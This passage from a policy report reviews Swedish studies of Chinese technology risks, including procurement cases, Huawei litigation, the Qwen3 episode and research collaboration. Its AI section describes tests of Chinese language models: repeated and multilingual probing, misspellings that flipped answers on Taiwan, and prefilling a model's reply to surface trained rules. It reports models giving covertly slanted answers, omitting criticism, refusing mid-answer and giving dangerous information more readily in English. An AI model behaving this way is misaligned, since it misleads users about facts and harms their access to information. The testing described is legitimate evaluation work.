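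Other Swedish institutions have covered the subject in more depth. *China's AI Ecosystem* (Johansson 2022), written for the Stockholm School of Economics, surveys policy, investment, companies, research and talent, and advises Swedish companies on fierce competition, geopolitics and changing regulations. The school says that Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, paid for the work. The study appeared in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and is now mainly of historical interest.

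### Tests for the Psychological Defence Agency

The most detailed recent work is *Guided Intelligence*, which the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded and published. The agency's job is to counter foreign influence on Swedish opinion. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, wrote the report and is responsible for its conclusions. Colville and colleagues examined whether Chinese AI models carry the Communist Party's "public opinion guidance" abroad, by which they mean both steering and suppressing what people read.

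The testers put politically sensitive questions to models from ten companies, in several languages. Some models were Chinese originals and others were foreign products built on them. The testers opened a new chat for each question, and if they had reason to doubt the first answer, they asked the question three times. They ran most models on their own computers or through outside hosts, because the developers' own websites add another layer of filtering. They sorted slanted answers into two types. "Hard propaganda" repeats official slogans and is easy to spot, whereas "soft propaganda" looks like a normal answer but plays down criticism or leaves out awkward facts.

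All ten companies' models showed some such guidance, but the amount varied greatly. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 could discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and was slanted mostly in subtler ways. The newer Qwen3, which a Swedish public agency has used, was more restrictive. Its English answers aggressively defended Chinese policy in Xinjiang, while its Thai and Hindi answers cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking kept close to the official line when run without internet access. The online version drew on foreign sources and gave more balanced answers to some questions, but it began to answer others and then stopped and refused.

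Foreign developers who built on Chinese models had not always removed the slant. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users built on a DeepSeek model, gave a balanced answer when asked in English about Taiwan's history as "its own country". When the testers misspelled "its" as "it's", it said Taiwan had always belonged to China. A Japanese model built on Qwen2.5 acknowledged that Japan controlled the Senkaku Islands, but called them Chinese territory when the question included their Chinese name. The report also found that some Chinese models provided dangerous information more readily in English than in Chinese.

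These examples show that guidance can persist when models are adapted abroad, but the study is qualitative and gives no overall rates. Colville and colleagues also did not put the same political questions to a comparison group of Western models. Their evidence on hidden instructions is weaker than the slanted answers to ordinary questions. To expose a Qwen model's reasoning, they wrote its opening themselves, with a line about recalling what its training required it to say about China and the start of a numbered list. The model completed the list with rules such as staying positive, but a text generator might well produce such rules from this prompt even if its developers had never trained them in.

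Qwen was the base for 39 percent of the adapted models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. Many of the licences do not require developers to name the original model. Colville and colleagues describe how a developer could adapt and rename a DeepSeek model, which a European company could then offer to the public without mentioning DeepSeek. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially retrains a model takes on the heavier duties of a "provider", so it has a reason not to retrain the model to remove any slant. The report recommends that the EU require companies to disclose which model their product is built on, and that European developers use publicly funded computing power to find better retraining methods. Disclosure would cost companies little and would help buyers, but they could not learn from it alone how a particular version answers.

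## Swedish cases and surveys on technology security risks

Swedish public bodies have bought Chinese airport scanners, electricity meters and, more recently, an AI model. In the Centre's brief *Can Sweden's new public procurement legislation mitigate "China risk"?*, Cappelin (2026) reviews the security concerns about such purchases and asks whether a planned change in the law would help.

### Potential risks and actual evidence

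According to Cappelin, official Swedish warnings about China largely match four categories of risk that the European Commission set out in 2023: fragile supply chains, physical and cyber threats to critical infrastructure, technology leakage, and the use of economic dependence for coercion. All four can arise in public procurement. For example, a health service may depend on foreign medical products, and a contractor that runs a key system can gain influence over its customer.

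China's 2017 national intelligence law makes sensitive data a particular concern. According to Cappelin, the law obliges all Chinese citizens and companies to give the authorities information on request, so even a supplier with a clean record could have to cooperate. The law matters most when a supplier stores a customer's data or keeps a remote connection to equipment it has sold, because a company can hand over only information it can access.

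| Case | Feared harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE equipment in 5G networks (2020) | Access to critical communications | The telecoms regulator excluded both companies |
| Nuctech scanners at Arlanda airport (2022) | Sensitive data sent to China | The scanners are in use |
| Sanxing household electricity meters (2023) | Data leaks, remote power cuts | State-owned Vattenfall installed hundreds of thousands |
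| Volvo cars for police and customs (2023) | Movements and conversations relayed to China | Volvo said it had disabled the cars' connectivity |
| Lenovo computers (2025) | Sensitive data sent to China | The Public Employment Agency excluded Lenovo |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 model (2025) | Data leaks, control of infrastructure | The same agency deployed it, then suspended it |

Cappelin reports no security breach in any of these cases and writes that very few are known in Swedish procurement overall. The risks are mostly potential, and public descriptions of them are often vague. In another case, the Stockholm metro, observers worried that a Chinese tunnelling contractor would learn sensitive details about the infrastructure. The company was suspended in March 2026 for serious violations of safety standards, which had been a separate concern from the start.

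The lack of known breaches is only weakly reassuring, because covert data transfers are hard to detect and, as Cappelin notes, evidence from many countries shows that China has the means and motives to exploit such openings. The cases also cannot show how common the problem is, because Cappelin chose them from public debate and Sweden has no central register of public contracts from which to count Chinese suppliers. The defence research agency FOI had similar difficulty in 2022 when it tried to measure the Russian presence.

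Under the Protective Security Act of 2018, organisations that handle security-sensitive information must assess the risks of a purchase themselves. Some do so late or not at all. The airport operator Swedavia said it had made the required assessments before buying from Nuctech, a company the United States had blacklisted, and a Transport Agency inquiry did not block the purchase. Vattenfall said its assessment had raised no concerns about Sanxing. Outsiders have little basis for judging whether these assessments were sound.

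### Huawei in court

In 2020 the Swedish Post and Telecom Authority (PTS) required companies bidding for 5G frequencies to exclude equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It acted under the law on electronic communications, which gives the security services a clear advisory role. The rules that apply when a hospital or municipality buys equipment do not provide for such advice.

Huawei appealed and lost at every level. The first court, Förvaltningsrätten i Stockholm, examined whether China carries out activities that threaten Sweden's security, how Huawei is tied to the Chinese state, and what China's intelligence law means. A court can answer these questions without proof that Huawei has ever spied. PTS kept the exclusion for its next large frequency auction, in September 2023.

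Huawei had meanwhile taken the dispute to international arbitration, in a case registered in 2022. Its *Request for Arbitration* seeks compensation for all its losses under a 1982 investment treaty between Sweden and China. According to *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) from ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, the tribunal held its hearing in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024. The case was still pending when Cappelin wrote in 2026. A ruling for Huawei would require Sweden to pay compensation, but the tribunal is not deciding whether Huawei gets access to the network.

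### Lenovo and Qwen3 at the Public Employment Agency

The Public Employment Agency excluded Chinese suppliers from a contract for new computers, arguing that it had duties in national emergency preparedness and that Säpo, the Swedish Security Service, lists China as a country of concern. Lenovo, the world's largest maker of personal computers, sued. On 7 October 2025 the administrative court of appeal in Stockholm confirmed that the agency could exclude the company because of its Chinese ownership, as Amir and colleagues report.

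On 16 December the agency announced that it had shut down Qwen3 for IT security reasons. It had bought the model and used it "for some time". Cappelin writes that the agency was thought to have chosen it for its price, and that the director general stepped in after others raised concerns about sensitive information.

How much information was at risk depends on where the model ran. Cappelin writes that it was in the agency's "internal systems", which suggests a local copy, but internal software can also send questions to a model hosted elsewhere. Either is possible with Qwen3, which Alibaba offers both as a remote service and as open weights.

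With a remote service, everything a caseworker types or attaches goes to the provider's computers. If Alibaba operates them, Chinese authorities could demand the data under the intelligence law, and Alibaba could alter the model or cut off access. If the agency runs the open weights on its own servers, the text stays there. The weights are a file of numbers that a program uses to calculate the next piece of text, and they cannot send data to Alibaba unless the surrounding software provides a connection. If a European cloud company hosted a copy, the data would leave the agency but would not go to Alibaba.

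Juhlin, a project manager at the Swedish research institute RISE, drew the same distinction after news that an agency, unnamed in the article, had stopped using a language model. Juhlin argues that if no data leave the organisation, a model is not automatically more dangerous because of where its developers are. The remaining questions are about internal control, such as who may use the model, which records it can open, and how staff handle wrong answers.

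Cappelin's brief does not separate these situations. It lists leaked information and control of infrastructure as the fears about Qwen3, but running an isolated local copy largely removes the risk of leaks. How much the model can control depends on the permissions the agency grants. It has no control if it only drafts letters, but an AI agent that can change records could do harm through an error or unwanted behaviour learned in training.

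Local hosting does not prevent slanted answers, which Colville and colleagues found in Chinese models they ran outside the developers' own services. The OECD's *French Treasury Halts Use of Alibaba's Qwen AI Over Biased Outputs* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that such answers led the French Treasury to stop a trial of Qwen in 2026. The Treasury had used the model for sensitive economic and policy work, where a slant towards China matters more than in most letters to job seekers.

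### The proposed procurement law

Swedish procurement law has so far treated bidders from inside and outside the EU alike. In November 2025 an inquiry proposed changing this, and the government took the proposal forward in January 2026. The main reason was to bring Swedish law into line with EU law, but the proposal also cites security. Suppliers from outside the EU could still bid, but they would no longer be guaranteed the right to take part or equal treatment. Each public buyer would decide whether to admit them, and could turn away bidders from an "antagonistic state", a term the proposal does not clearly define. As of spring 2026, the new rules were due to take effect at the beginning of 2027.

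These rules would probably not have kept Alibaba's Qwen3 out of the Public Employment Agency. They allow buyers to reject a supplier but do not require them to, and the agency wanted the product. They also apply to the supplier's origin, not the product's, so a Swedish IT company could still sell a system built on Qwen3. If an agency downloads the weights itself, there may be no supplier to reject.

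The agency itself (Arbetsförmedlingen, 2026) supported the change in its consultation reply but wanted stronger tools against suppliers from antagonistic states. It pointed out that the proposal does not explain how to treat a company that foreign owners control wholly or in part. That gap matters in Sweden, where the Chinese group Geely owns about 79 percent of Volvo Cars. The agency also wanted to be able to refuse subcontractors, because an attacker could enter a supply chain through them, and argued that the European Commission's guidance already allows this.

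The agency also objects that the inquiry did not change the separate law under which job seekers choose among approved service providers. It fears that a provider from an antagonistic state could use its access to the agency's systems to map dissidents. Most of the public cases describe possible harms less specifically.

The government received 62 replies by the April 2026 deadline, and most of the substantive ones supported the change. Cappelin groups the criticism around four problems:

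- Buyers would struggle to establish where a supplier comes from, and many asked for clearer guidance.
- Without a definition of an antagonistic state, a municipality could end up making foreign policy, and an exclusion could provoke retaliation.
- Chinese companies could still take part as subcontractors or through subsidiaries in the EU.
- Rejecting foreign bids could mean paying more or accepting lower quality.

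The proposal's impact assessment describes the cost as marginal because only about 5 percent of bidders come from outside the EU. Cappelin objects that this figure counts procurements and ignores their value. China is also an important source of medical products, and its companies increasingly compete on quality as well as price. A blanket ban would remove many of the risks but could be expensive, and China might retaliate.

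Cappelin therefore wants buyers to judge in each case whether a bidder's nationality creates a risk. Public bodies should get better at such assessments, the security services and expert agencies should explain the dangers more actively, and the government needs a more usable definition of an antagonistic state. Legislators should also look for ways to regulate products and services from foreign subcontractors. This last recommendation comes closest to addressing the Qwen3 problem, although it would not cover a model that an agency downloads itself.

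Case-by-case assessment requires expertise that few municipalities have. For foreign investment, Sweden instead relies on a central body, the Inspectorate of Strategic Products, which has screened investments in sensitive sectors since December 2023. The inspectorate set strict conditions for a SEK 13 billion battery materials factory that the Chinese company Putailai planned in Timrå. Putailai dropped the project in March 2025. Procurement involves far more decisions than investment screening, so a central body could not review them all, but it could advise on the most sensitive ones.

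### TikTok and everyday technology

Some Chinese technology reaches public bodies through apps on employees' phones, without any purchase. Several Swedish agencies had banned TikTok from work phones by 2020, and the Government Offices followed in 2022. According to the Centre's annual review for 2023, many more joined them in March that year, including the Armed Forces, the Transport Agency and the Prison and Probation Service. They were concerned that the Chinese state might obtain user data through TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. The immediate trigger was a US congressional hearing at which TikTok's chief executive failed to dispel the doubts. The Swedish government did not impose a general ban.

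Such bans protect work devices, but TikTok remains popular. Amir and colleagues note that it was Sweden's fifth most used social media service by daily use in 2025. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek launched in January that year, and several Swedish companies and organisations restricted its use over cybersecurity concerns.

The Chinese shopping platforms Temu and Shein have sold goods worth nearly SEK 18 billion in Sweden since they launched there, according to an estimate based on their VAT returns. Critics mainly object to banned chemicals, misleading discounts and duty-free parcels. These are problems of consumer protection and fair competition, and they provide little evidence about whether Chinese technology threatens national security.

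### Research with Chinese partners

Universities face a similar problem with research security, the protection of research from theft, military misuse and political pressure by foreign states. *Swedish research collaborations with China still increasing, but politically more difficult* (Mo Welin and Sundqvist, 2025) combines publication data with a survey. The Centre carried out the study with Mälardalen University, and the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded it.

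The publication data come from Web of Science, a database that mostly covers science and technology. The number of articles with authors in both Sweden and China rose from 194 in 2001 to about 5,088 in 2024, making China Sweden's fourth largest research partner. Growth shows signs of slowing, but collaboration has not declined as it has between China and the United States. At KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, 18 percent of publications in 2021–2025 had a co-author in China, the highest share in the country.

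Much of the increase comes from larger international projects. Articles written only by researchers in Sweden and China rose from 119 to 1,663, but their share of all joint articles fell from 61 to 33 percent. On a paper with authors from many countries, the Swedish and Chinese researchers may hardly have worked together. Publication counts also cannot show whether a collaboration involved sensitive technology.

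Mo Welin and Sundqvist identified 473 researchers in Sweden who had published with colleagues in China between 2021 and 2024. Of these, 96 (20 percent) completed the survey in spring 2025. Nine in ten respondents worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 85 percent were men and 30 percent were born in China.

| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Their own cooperation with China had worked well | 89% |
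| Cooperation with Chinese universities was valuable in their field | 88% |
| Political obstacles had reduced cooperation between the countries | 57% |
| Expressing political views could harm their cooperation | 39% |
| Scholars risked unjust surveillance by Chinese authorities | 34% |
| Travel to China might affect their safety | 16% |

Mo Welin and Sundqvist estimate that their 473 researchers make up a very high proportion of those who work with China. This is hard to reconcile with their publication data, because these researchers would have had to average more than ten articles each to account for all 5,088 joint articles in 2024. The low response rate adds to the uncertainty, because people with strong views or bad experiences may have been more likely to answer.

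That 57 percent saw a reduction seems to contradict the rising number of articles. Mo Welin and Sundqvist suggest that researchers who had met obstacles may have been overrepresented, or that collaboration would otherwise have grown faster. Individual researchers may also have continued collaborating quietly while universities cancelled formal agreements. Articles often appear years after a project begins, so the decline may not yet show in the data.

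### Suspicion and security

Many respondents were frustrated with Swedish universities. One said that a university had ended all work, in any subject, with the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven Chinese universities close to the military, and compared the process to a "witch hunt". Another said that four good candidates had failed a "security check" in a year, and that only Chinese applicants were checked. A third lost an approved project after a new head of security advised against it. Several regretted that they could no longer take doctoral students funded by the China Scholarship Council, a state body. These are individual accounts and do not include the universities' reasons.

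In 2023 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that researchers with ties to China's military had worked with colleagues at Swedish universities, in some cases with Swedish state funding. Dagens Nyheter examined the China Scholarship Council's contracts, which require students to declare loyalty to the Communist Party. All Swedish universities have since paused their cooperation with the council. Säpo and the military intelligence service warn that China wants Swedish technology for its own security aims. Swedish researchers find it hard to check a Chinese partner's background because little information is public.

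Scientists can often judge better than security officers whether a project is sensitive, which is a good argument against ending collaboration with a whole university regardless of subject. But scientists may not know who else will use the results. Someone whose work had helped a weapons programme could truthfully report that the collaboration had gone well, so the 89 percent figure is no evidence that technology has stayed out of military hands.

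The figures on surveillance and self-censorship have limits too. The 34 percent, about 33 people, were judging a risk to scholars in general, so their answers do not show how many scholars Chinese authorities had watched. One respondent reported physical intimidation or detention by the authorities. Mo Welin and Sundqvist note that others may have kept quiet because the subject is sensitive, which could explain why nobody described the pressure that China is known to put on people of Chinese background at foreign universities. The survey also left out researchers who had avoided China or stopped publishing with Chinese colleagues before 2021.

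Scholars who study China itself report more problems. In a companion study that Amir and colleagues summarise, they were commonly refused visas or access to archives, and many saw a risk of self-censorship. An international comparison suggested that they were somewhat more exposed than their counterparts in other countries. An engineer's good experience is therefore a poor guide to conditions for research on Chinese politics.

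Mo Welin and Sundqvist accept that some caution is legitimate, and their advice is about how universities apply it. They want researchers to learn more about China's political system and universities to appoint security advisers with an academic background. These advisers could examine a project's subject as well as the partner's name, and explain refusals to the researchers affected.
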